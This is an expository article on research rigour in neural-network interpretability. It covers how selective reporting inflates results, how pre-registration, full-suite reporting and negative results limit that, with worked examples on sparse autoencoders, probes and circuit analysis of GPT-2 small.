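# Pre-registration, full-suite reporting and negative results in interpretability research

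## How interpretability methods are tested and how selective reporting misleads

Interpretability research studies which quantities inside a neural network correspond to which concepts, and which parts of the network produce which behaviour. Developers design how a large language model is trained, but nobody writes its inner workings, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. A typical paper presents an explanation of some behaviour, or a new method for finding explanations, and reports experiments meant to show that it works.

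The person who invents an interpretability method usually also picks the network, tasks, metric and rival method used to test it, and can often pick them after seeing which combination looks best. Three norms are meant to limit this: fixing tests in advance (pre-registration), reporting the result of every test in a fixed collection (full-suite reporting) and publishing findings that a method did not help (negative results).

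### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model converts text into numbers called activations, with one list of them per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer.

The simplest tool for studying a model's activations is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a yes or a no. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers probing on 113 datasets. In one of them, the input is an athlete's name and the label is whether the athlete plays basketball. The researchers run each name through the model, record the activations at the last token and fit the weights to the labels. If the probe then gives the right answer for new names (Jimmy Butler yes, Steve Balboni no), the activations carry information about the sport.

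They score probes by AUC (area under the ROC curve). For a probe that detects basketball players, this is the chance that it gives a random basketball player a higher score than a random athlete from another sport. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small two-layer network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations. Its first layer turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, and its second layer turns z back into an approximation of x:

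z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training penalises the distance between x and x̂, and also penalises z for having many active entries. The SAE therefore has to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. These items are called latents, and researchers hope that each one stands for one concept a person would recognise. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that became active on mentions of living rooms. Used alone to classify whether an English sentence contained the phrase, it had an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all, so "living rooms" was a reasonable label but too broad.

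A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies the early language model GPT-2 small. After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper traces this to several groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-Inhibition Heads reduce attention to the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the other name.

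### Working without an answer key

Researchers who claim that a latent means "living rooms", or that eight heads implement a rule of grammar, usually have no known answer to check the claim against, as they would have with an image classifier and labelled photographs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point to toy networks as an exception. Researchers write the weights of these networks by hand or compile them from a short program, so they can test whether a method recovers the program. No such program exists for a model that acquired its abilities in training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues also criticize the field for commonly treating hypotheses about network components as conclusions.

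Without an answer key, researchers usually use a proxy metric, which is easy to measure and should correlate with the quality of an explanation. An obvious one for SAEs is how closely x̂ matches x. Others come from SAEBench, a widely used task suite (a fixed collection of tasks or metrics for comparing methods). Chanin (2026) audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and two did badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the latents most closely tied to one concept and measures whether the probe for that concept degrades more than the probes for related ones. At one of its settings, the score fell during training, so an untrained SAE would count as better than a trained one. Chanin tested the other, Spurious Correlation Removal, on artificial activations built from a dictionary of 16,384 known features. At some settings, its scores fell as the SAEs got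 closer to the true features.

Because of doubts about proxies, researchers have moved towards downstream tasks, which are practical jobs such as classifying text, removing a bias from a classifier or making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A method succeeds at these if it beats a baseline, the simpler or standard way of doing the same job, so success does not depend on anyone's idea of what the true concepts are. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really advance understanding, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

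Testing methods on downstream tasks seems right, but there is no agreed list of tasks, so researchers whose method fails at one can always try another. Sharkey and colleagues want fair comparisons against relevant baselines on tasks that the author has not cherry-picked, and they note that such comparisons are still relatively uncommon.

### The choices open to an author

Suppose a paper claims that a new SAE makes better probes. Its author had to choose a model, a layer, a set of tasks, a metric, a weaker or stronger baseline, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of the SAE's dictionary) and a random seed (the number that fixes the random elements of training and evaluation). *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts seven analytic choices in circuit research. Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom when they are defensible and an author can make them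 after seeing the data. Seven choices with three options each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 different analyses.

Some of these choices, such as the strength of the baseline, can decide which method wins. Kantamneni and colleagues first let SAE probes use every token of a text while the baseline used only the last one, and the SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets. They then kept the SAEs the same but gave the baseline a good way to combine tokens too, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

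The choice of metric can also mislead readers about circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* compares its full circuit with a naive one that leaves out several groups of heads. The two score about the same on faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. A completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares what remains. The naive circuit does worse than the full one on this test when heads are removed at random or group by group. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, both circuits did similarly badly. Someone arguing for the naive circuit could report only its faithfulness score, which would be accurate but would leave out its poor completeness results.

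The choice of random seed can change which method scores best. Chanin trained four variants of a single SAE design with three random seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. On nine of the metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who used only one seed would have picked a winner on those metrics largely by chance.

Choosing hyperparameters on test data inflates results, a mistake that Kantamneni and colleagues describe and take care to avoid. Suppose a researcher trains probes on many SAEs, keeps the one with the highest test score and compares it with the baseline. Its score will be too high because the researcher used the test data to choose it. The researcher can avoid this by choosing on separate validation data and only then looking at the test data.

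Selective reporting means publishing only the tasks, metrics, baselines or settings that favour the claim. It can happen without dishonesty. Research code rarely works at first, so researchers adjust it until it does, then report the settings at which it first worked.

### The arithmetic of selection

How much can selection achieve when there is nothing to find? Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, and that on any one task a statistical test wrongly declares it the winner 5% of the time. On m independent tasks the chance of no false win is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so the chance of at least one is

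1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

A useless method tested on 20 independent tasks at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. An author who reports only the best task will therefore be able to present the method as a success more often than not.

A related calculation gives the size of the illusion. Let m equally good variants receive scores that differ only by normally distributed noise. For the top score to equal x, one variant has to land on x and the other m − 1 below it. With φ for the normal density and Φ for the probability of landing below x, the expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean, is

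∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

For 20 variants the result is 1.87.

| Tasks or variants (m) | Chance of at least one false win, independent tasks | Best score above the mean, independent (in standard deviations) | Best score above the mean, correlation 0.5 (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 1.32 |
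| 30 | 79% | 2.04 | 1.44 |

How much a gain of 1.87 standard deviations changes a score depends on how noisy the metric is. Chanin ran Targeted Probe Perturbation at one common setting five times on the same SAE, changing only the seed, and got a mean of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. With that much noise, someone who tried 20 modifications that had no effect and kept the best result would get, on average, a score of about 0.133, roughly 40% above the mean. The most reliable metric in the audit, a probing test that uses 113 datasets, had a mean of 0.800 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so the same selection would add less than 0.004.

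Real tasks are seldom independent. Two sentiment datasets will tend to favour the same method, and so will two metrics computed from the same run. A simple way to model this, which *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses for equally correlated scores, splits each score into a part common to all tasks and a part of its own:

Xᵢ = √ρ · Z₀ + √(1−ρ) · Zᵢ

Here ρ is the correlation between any two tasks. The common part Z₀ shifts every score equally and cannot make one stand out, so the expected lead of the best score is multiplied by √(1−ρ). For 20 tasks, it drops from 1.87 to 1.32 when ρ is 0.5, and to 0.59 when ρ is 0.9. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to extend results from the independent case to any such correlation. The chance of a false win also falls. For 20 tasks and a one-sided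 test, it is about 34% when ρ is 0.5, compared with 64% when the tasks are independent.

Correlation between task results reduces how much cherry-picking can inflate a reported score, but it also makes an honest average less informative. The noise in an average over 20 independent tasks is about 0.22 of the noise in a single task. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.72, because the noise that tasks share doesn't average out. A lucky seed can raise a method's scores across the whole suite, so 20 wins from such a seed are much weaker evidence than 20 independent wins.

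All of this assumed that the methods were equally good, but selective reporting can also mislead when some are better than others, because most methods have some tasks that suit them. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on different selections from 13 datasets. An author who chose just four datasets, which the paper gives as the usual number in that field, could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%. The percentages would surely differ for interpretability methods, but the mechanism is not specific to forecasting.

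*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a well-known collection of time-series datasets, demonstrates how selective reporting can mislead. It presents an idea its authors considered vacuous and shows it beating the standard baseline on all 20 datasets they chose to report. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way of telling whether such a subset was picked before or after the results were computed. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run also can't apply the standard remedy for multiple tests, a stricter threshold such as the Bonferroni correction (0.05/20 = 0.0025 for 20 tests).

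### The dead salmon

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis at the time, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model from Google, with its weights set at random, so it had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence and ran two ordinary analyses. One tested the correlation between the reviews' sentiment and each main direction of variation in each layer, and found some correlations that were nominally significant (p < 0.05). The other trained a simple probe to predict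 the sentiment, and the probe did better than chance.

The correlations appear because running many tests produces some by chance. The analysis deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests, and the correlations are not expected to survive one. The probe result is harder to dismiss, because information from the words themselves can pass through random layers and remain detectable. The probe's accuracy is real, but it does not show that the network computes sentiment.

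Comparing the trained model with randomly initialised copies guards against that mistake. A larger version of the experiment, with 1,000 sentences, compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 such copies. Every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. On a second task, labelling words by part of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the random networks. The p-value is (r + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of random networks and r is the number that score at least as high as the trained one. Twenty random networks are enough to get below p = 0.05 if none of them scores that high.

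*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the ways an explanation can fail into four types. Estimation error covers variation across seeds, datasets and hyperparameters, and missing corrections for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the network poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A claim mismatch means that the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another. For example, a probe may detect sentiment in a network that does not compute it.

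Reporting norms help most with estimation error, since a reader who knows how many tests an author ran can correct for multiple testing. They also partly reduce the mismatch between claims and evidence, because an author who must write down beforehand which comparison would support which claim is more likely to think of comparing against random networks and less free to drop that comparison later. But probe accuracy, even when honestly reported on a hundred tasks, is evidence about what a probe can extract, and a claim about what the network uses needs a different experiment. For misspecification, reporting can at most make a poor fit visible.

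Pre-registration and full reporting cannot fix non-identifiability, where several different explanations fit the same results. The paper gives an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The output stays correct if only one of them is deleted, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Two researchers could pre-register the same faithfulness test, run it on every input and publish everything, yet one could report A as the mechanism and the other B. Preferring small circuits would not settle the question, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 would, because the real network then outputs 1 while the circuit {B} predicts 0. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper describes this as the deeper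 problem, which is probably right.

### Three norms and where each one acts

In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) distinguish methodological rigour (whether methods are appropriate and properly applied) from reporting rigour (what researchers report and how). They argue that AI researchers mostly think of rigour as methodological. The three norms mainly concern reporting, though pre-registration also shapes how people design their experiments.

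Pre-registration is a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, tasks, metrics and decision rules, made before the results exist or at least before the author has seen them. The author can still make any of the choices listed above, but has to do so without knowing which ones make the method look better. The record also separates confirmatory work, which tests a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which searches for a claim worth testing. A stricter form is the registered report, where reviewers accept a paper based on its plan before there are any results.

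Full-suite reporting applies at the write-up stage and means publishing a method's results on every task and metric in a suite, including those where it lost. The reader knows m and can see whether a win is typical or due to luck. Full-suite reporting does not require pre-registration, provided that someone else set the suite's tasks and metrics. The author can still choose which suite to use, how much to tune the baseline and how many seeds to try before the reported run.

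The norm of publishing negative results applies once a study is finished, when authors decide whether to submit it and editors decide whether to accept it. A negative result, or null result, is a finding that an expected effect or advantage did not appear. Selective reporting can mislead across papers just as it does within one. If 20 groups each test a useless method on one task, with a 5% chance of a false positive, and only those who see a win write it up, there is a 64% chance that the literature will contain at least one success and no failures. Each of those papers could fully meet the other two norms, pre-registration and full-suite reporting. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for published findings that SAEs did not help on a downstream task and knew of two, one on separating geographic facts and one on making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons.

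## What a pre-registration for an interpretability study contains

A pre-registration is usually a short form that researchers fill in before they run an experiment. The form on AsPredicted, a website for registering studies, has eight questions. Researchers state whether any data exist yet, what hypothesis they are testing, what they will measure and how, which conditions they will compare, which analyses they will run, which observations they will exclude and how much data they will collect. The last question is for anything else they want on record. Fixing the amount of data prevents optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until the result favours their hypothesis. In an interpretability study, they could do this by adding prompts, tasks or random seeds until the result is favourable.

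AsPredicted's form suits experiments on people. In natural language processing (NLP), the subjects are models and the data are their outputs, as van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer point out in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). The datasets are often public and years old, so a rule that no data may exist before registration would exclude most studies. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think it is typically fine to register as long as the system's outputs and scores don't exist yet, and they want authors to state how familiar they are with the dataset. In an interpretability study, researchers would have to register before seeing results such as probe scores or the effects of removing a component.

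### From the plan to the paper

AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF) store the submitted form with a date and let authors keep it private so that nobody can copy the idea. OSF limits the private period to four years, while AsPredicted sets no limit. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, suggest a lighter option for people who already write code, which is to commit the plan to the project's code repository. But authors can set the dates in a private repository themselves, so a copy held by somebody else is better evidence of when the plan was written.

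The researcher then runs the study and reports every planned analysis, whatever it showed. Analyses thought of later can go into the paper too, labelled as exploratory. Plans usually change, and both papers accept this as long as the researcher discloses the changes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also ask for the reasons. A useful log entry has the date, the old and new rules, the reason for the change, and whether the researcher had already seen any results. The last item matters most, because a change made before the researcher saw any results cannot have been a response to them.

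Pre-registration does not stop someone who is determined to cheat. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention researchers who register several versions of a plan, or who register a study after running it.

An ordinary pre-registration involves no reviewers and no promise of publication. In a registered report, researchers send the plan to a journal or conference, and reviewers judge the question and the design before there are any results. Reviewers can ask for changes while flaws are still easy to fix, which is useful when the experiment is expensive. Once they accept the plan, the venue commits to publishing the study if it is carried out as agreed, even if the result is negative. The drawback is that somebody has to find qualified reviewers for each plan, whereas a website can time-stamp any number of plans.

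### Hypotheses that can fail

Proposals of this kind reached interpretability through an argument about hypotheses. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their two case studies was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Earlier researchers had randomised all of a network's parameters and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network at all. The maps looked convincing because people find edges informative. Many saliency studies had no clear baseline for comparison, so they could not have exposed the problem.

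Leavitt and Morcos did not propose pre-registration. What they offered was a way of writing its most important entry, the hypothesis, which they demonstrated by improving one example three times:

- **Very weak:** neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how a network works. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no agreed meaning.
- **Weak:** if such selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This can be false, but finding some would prove little, since a few might exist by chance.
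- **Average:** if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. Now there is an experiment and a predicted result.
- **Strong:** removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on patterns spread across neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

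The strong version of the hypothesis includes a rival explanation that predicts different results, so it is falsifiable in principle. It would still be incomplete as a pre-registration, because a researcher could keep it from being falsified by making choices after seeing the data. These include which network to use, how selective a neuron must be to count, which images contain round objects and how closely the damage must follow selectivity.

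Hypotheses in circuit research are more falsifiable than those based on saliency maps were. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable. For a claim that an internal fault causes bad behaviour, the paper calls for a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. An author can write down at least the criteria beforehand.

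### The NeurIPS workshops

In December 2020, after a small trial in computer vision, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues tried the full procedure at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), they argued that machine learning rewarded authors for beating the best existing score, so negative results went unpublished and other groups wastefully repeated the work. They invited papers with an experimental protocol and no results. They called this pre-registration, although it is more usually called a registered report.

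PMLR's volume of the finished papers, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, has 23 entries on subjects such as video generation, hand-pose estimation and federated learning. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues reported several requests to repeat the workshop, and they organised another for December 2021.

According to the website for the second workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages in September, learned the decision in October and had until early May 2022 to submit the results. Second-stage reviewers would check that the authors had made a good-faith attempt at the experiments they had proposed. One of the ten accepted proposals, IteROAR by Palacio and colleagues, was on interpretability. It described a plan to quantify how well feature-importance methods work.

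Only three of the ten appear among the results papers that dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists under *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021*, and IteROAR is not one of the three. The other seven may have been published elsewhere, since submitting to the results volume was optional, or they may have been dropped. dblp's list of the workshop's editions, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, stops at 2021.

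Most of the 2021 proposals did not make it into the volume, despite the promise to publish negative results. Authors got a talk or poster at a major conference once their proposal was accepted, and then had months of experiments to run for a workshop volume. That seems a weak incentive to finish and may explain why so few did, but this is only a guess.

### Two templates

Van Miltenburg and colleagues took a less demanding approach, writing lists of questions for different types of NLP paper. They had found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, that mentioned pre-registration, and two of those shared their own plans.

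For an ordinary experiment, the questions cover the hypotheses, variables, parameter settings, data split and analysis. Two of the other lists would fit interpretability well. The list for reproductions covers what would count as success or failure and what margin of error is allowed. The list for error analyses, in which researchers read a system's outputs and sort its mistakes, covers which mistakes they expect, how they will sample the outputs and how they will check the reliability of the judges. Researchers who label SAE latents do much the same when they read texts that activate a latent and decide what it stands for. If they fix the sampling rule beforehand, they can't show only the texts that fit the label.

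The paper also discusses an objection from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses without first looking at data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues agree that this is also true of NLP. They suggest following up a discovery with a registered replication on a new test set, or registering only one part of a study, such as the human evaluation.

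Hofman and colleagues' pre-registration template for predictive modeling has two phases, because researchers normally try many versions of a model before choosing one, and a plan that fixed the model at the start would be needlessly strict. In Phase A, before any training, the researcher states the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, how the training and test data are built, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. The researcher then trains and tunes freely. In Phase B, after tuning but before evaluating on the test data, the researcher records the final method, its seeds and hyperparameters, whether anyone has already accessed the test data, any secondary analyses, and any changes to the Phase A answers.

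Their example of why Phase A matters is a project to predict how often people will share a social-media post. Very few posts get ten or more shares, so a researcher who predicts whether a post will reach ten can report an accuracy near 100%. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. Keeping the test set untouched would not protect readers here, because the researcher's choice of question is what misleads them.

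Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students planned how to predict depression in teenagers from a survey, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Before the session, the researchers gave them training data with shuffled outcome columns, so they could examine every variable but could not see which predictors went with which outcome. An interpretability researcher could likewise debug a whole probing pipeline on shuffled labels before registering the plan.

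Phase A gave the students the most trouble. Several listed options they might try instead of committing to one, and the researchers had to remind them to specify how they would transform the data or average a metric over classes. One student registered a plan to fill missing values with the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, but kept the mean because of the protocol.

The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for instance after retuning hyperparameters, which would have made their final scores unreliable unless they reported every attempt. Two of those three also wanted to be able to keep updating the registration, which defeats its purpose. Five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure.

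The study can't show how much the template improves results, because it had only six students and no comparison group, and it asked about a hypothetical situation. It is better evidence that filling in a form doesn't teach people why the form exists, since half the students still planned to reuse the test data when asked an hour after hearing the explanation. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, one of the template's designers, describes pre-registration as still an honour system and warns against treating it as a mark of good science.

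### Predict, intervene, validate

These templates were for machine learning in general. In 2026, Bugaud published a procedure for interpretability called Predict-Intervene-Validate in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, which are small recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The mechanism studied was a set of dimensions in that state that do not vary with the input.

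**Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers the measure used to make it (the "certificate"), and only then generates the test data. Bugaud tested the prediction blind on 300 newly trained networks and got an AUC of 0.97 for telling networks with the predicted property from those without it. At a cut-off registered in advance, 97.8% of the networks that the certificate flagged had the property, and it flagged 92.0% of those that had it.

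Bugaud also set thresholds in advance for 15 hypotheses, and 13 failed. Reporting the failures lets a reader judge how easily the other two could have passed by luck.

The researcher intervenes on the mechanism directly, by editing weights or holding activations at fixed values. A stronger intervention should have a stronger effect, and control interventions should rule out other explanations. Bugaud's edits produced the expected break in all 393 cases.

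In the validation step, the researcher tests whether the claim, rather than the network, generalizes beyond the conditions it came from. All hyperparameters stay fixed, so nobody can tune the method until the claim holds again. In one such test, at 12.5 times the original scale, the claim held in all 160 cases.

These numbers are impressive, but small recurrent networks are about as favourable a setting as one could choose, because Bugaud could train 300 fresh ones. The framework is for claims about populations of networks. A claim about one particular language model has no such population, because nobody will train GPT-2 small 300 times to check a circuit. Researchers testing such a claim would have to hold out something else, such as new prompts or a related model, which would support a narrower claim.

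### What to declare about an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a reporting procedure that also works for a single network. Authors begin by declaring their task, which has three parts: the questions about the network that the explanation should answer (μ), the form the explanation may take, and the measure of error (D). The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

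L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's true answer to q, e's answer to q)

In the usual test of a circuit, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is removed, an explanation is any subset of the network's components, and D is the distance between two output distributions. Circuit researchers already make all three choices, though often by convention and without discussing them.

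Authors report how much error remains under the best explanation they found, and how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and analysis choices. If several explanations fit equally well, they report all of them instead of picking one. They also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternative explanations they have not ruled out.

The last step is to compare the result with a computational null, a version of the network from which the researcher has removed the mechanism in question. Randomising every weight, as in the BERT experiment, is one of several ways to build one. Another is to randomise only the later blocks and keep the input embeddings, which shows what the later computation adds.

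The paper tests linear probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, far better than guessing, and still explained about 38% after passing through transformer blocks with random weights. The trained model did only slightly better than the random blocks in most layers, although its lead was statistically clear by the final layers. The embeddings alone would therefore have met a pre-registered criterion of "better than chance".

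Many of these nulls take little compute. For a method applied to a trained model, several need at most one pass through the network. The paper exempts exploratory work.

This procedure governs reporting, and by the paper's own account an author can still choose a task on which their preferred explanation does best, provided they disclose the choice. Registering the task beforehand would largely prevent this, because the author would have to choose it before knowing which explanation it favours. The paper mentions pre-registration only briefly, as one of the things that would help later researchers combine results.

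Two other papers deal with how much data to collect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines every score as an average over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. Trials on small image networks and on the GPT-2 circuit for names showed that scores can depend on the distribution of interventions, which is easy to overlook. The method is also "anytime-valid", meaning that researchers can watch the results arrive and stop when they are clear without raising the risk of a false positive. They could do this instead of fixing the sample size in advance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) has researchers set the amount in advance. A pilot experiment gives a good enough estimate of how much evidence a claim about a mechanism will need, so they can register that amount along with the claim, as people running clinical trials do.

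### A worked plan

The plan below is an invented example for a study of whether probes on SAE latents beat ordinary linear probes. It contains what a real plan would need.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 100 labelled training texts per task, probes on SAE latents have a higher average AUC than linear probes on raw activations |
| Models and layers | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21; Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
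| SAEs | Public SAEs for those layers: the smallest dictionary on offer and, within that size, the SAE whose average number of active latents is closest to 50 |
| Tasks | 80 yes-or-no text classification tasks in an attached list, each from a different dataset, plus 10 reserves in a fixed order |
| Baseline | Logistic regression on the raw activations |
| Null | The same SAE probe on an SAE with random weights |
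| Tuning budget | 20 hyperparameter settings per task for every method; all methods average over the same tokens |
| Rule for choosing hyperparameters | Highest average AUC in five-fold cross-validation on the 100 training texts; ties go to the simpler probe |
| Primary metric | Test AUC of the SAE probe minus that of the baseline, averaged over both models and five seeds, then over tasks |
| Smallest difference that counts | 0.01 |
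| Exclusions | Duplicate texts; any task with fewer than 1,100 texts left, or with under 20% in the smaller class (the next reserve replaces it). No exclusions based on scores. A run that fails twice scores 0.5 |

The claim is about small training sets because a ready-made dictionary of concepts would plausibly help most there. The task list excludes the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used, since anyone writing this plan has probably read their results. The plan includes equal treatment of tokens because that choice alone changed how often SAE probes won in their study.

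The smallest difference that counts depends on how large a gain the researcher thinks would justify the trouble of using an SAE. Other researchers might choose 0.005 or 0.02. The researcher has to record the threshold before seeing the results, because afterwards they could call almost any gain important.

The plan also has to say how the numbers will lead to a conclusion. Let d be the average difference over n tasks, s the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, and t the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval (about 1.99 for 80 tasks). The interval is

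d ± t · s / √n

| 95% interval for the average difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.01 | SAE probes have a useful advantage in this setting |
| Entirely below 0.01 | SAE probes have no useful advantage; if it is also entirely below 0, they are worse |
| Includes 0.01 | Inconclusive, and the paper's abstract has to say so |

If SAE probes win but the interval for their lead over the null, the random SAE, includes zero, the author may report the win but not credit it to the concepts in the dictionary. Because the interval reflects variation between tasks and the study includes only two models, the conclusion applies only to those two.

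Suppose the choice of 80 tasks is based on a pilot on 20 other tasks, which gave s = 0.03. With 80 tasks, the interval would be about ±0.007. If the two methods are equally good, the study would have an 84% chance of ruling out a useful advantage, compared with 53% for 40 tasks. But a pilot of 20 tasks is small enough that the true s could plausibly be as high as 0.044, which would lower the chance with 80 tasks to about 50%. A cautious author would run a larger pilot or add tasks before registering.

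The author uploads this plan to OSF and then starts tuning. After tuning, the author adds a second dated entry with the chosen hyperparameters and the code version. The author computes the test scores only after adding this entry, and only once.

Suppose that during tuning the author notices that the texts in task 37 begin with the name of their category, so any probe can classify them from that name alone. The author replaces the task with the first reserve task and adds a dated entry to the log, giving the reason and noting that nobody has seen any test scores. If the author notices the problem only after seeing the test scores, the paper has to report the result both with and without task 37.

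## What pre-registered interpretability studies have done and found

Researchers published at least ten pre-registered interpretability studies in 2026. The four with the most complete records have one or two authors each and mostly use small or old models, so carrying out a whole plan, including the parts that failed, took few resources.

### Thousands of analyses of one circuit

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same circuit-finding software on the same model would report the same findings. The motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach decisions. A circuit is a poor basis for that documentation if a second analyst's findings would contradict the first's.

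Mahale's study is a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every defensible combination of analysis choices and report the spread of results. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task (the one with Mary and John), and took each analysis option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options | Disagreement left if all analysts chose alike |
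|---|---|---|
| Metric that scores the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the signal on a removed connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective that guides the search | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt that supplies replacement signals | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the seven replacement methods never use an altered prompt, so the choices of method and altered prompt combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. The full grid therefore has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search objectives failed every time because of an error in the library's own code. Mahale reported the failure but did not repair the code, because the software was part of what the study was testing. That left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them,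 and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

A short program turned each circuit into a statement that a company could file. The statement said whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements. If N specifications produce claims and n_c of them produce claim c, it is

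F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose five analyses produce three claims of "early layers" and two of "late layers". There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, of which 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 8/20 = 60%.

Mahale predicted a flip rate above 20% and found 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, contradicted the first by describing a sparse circuit in the late layers. If all analysts agreed on the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, the flip rate would still be 59.4%.

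The prediction was fairly safe. With only two possible statements, a flip rate below 20% would need about 89% of analyses to agree, and earlier work had already found that several circuits can explain the same behaviour. The size of the result is therefore more informative than whether the prediction held.

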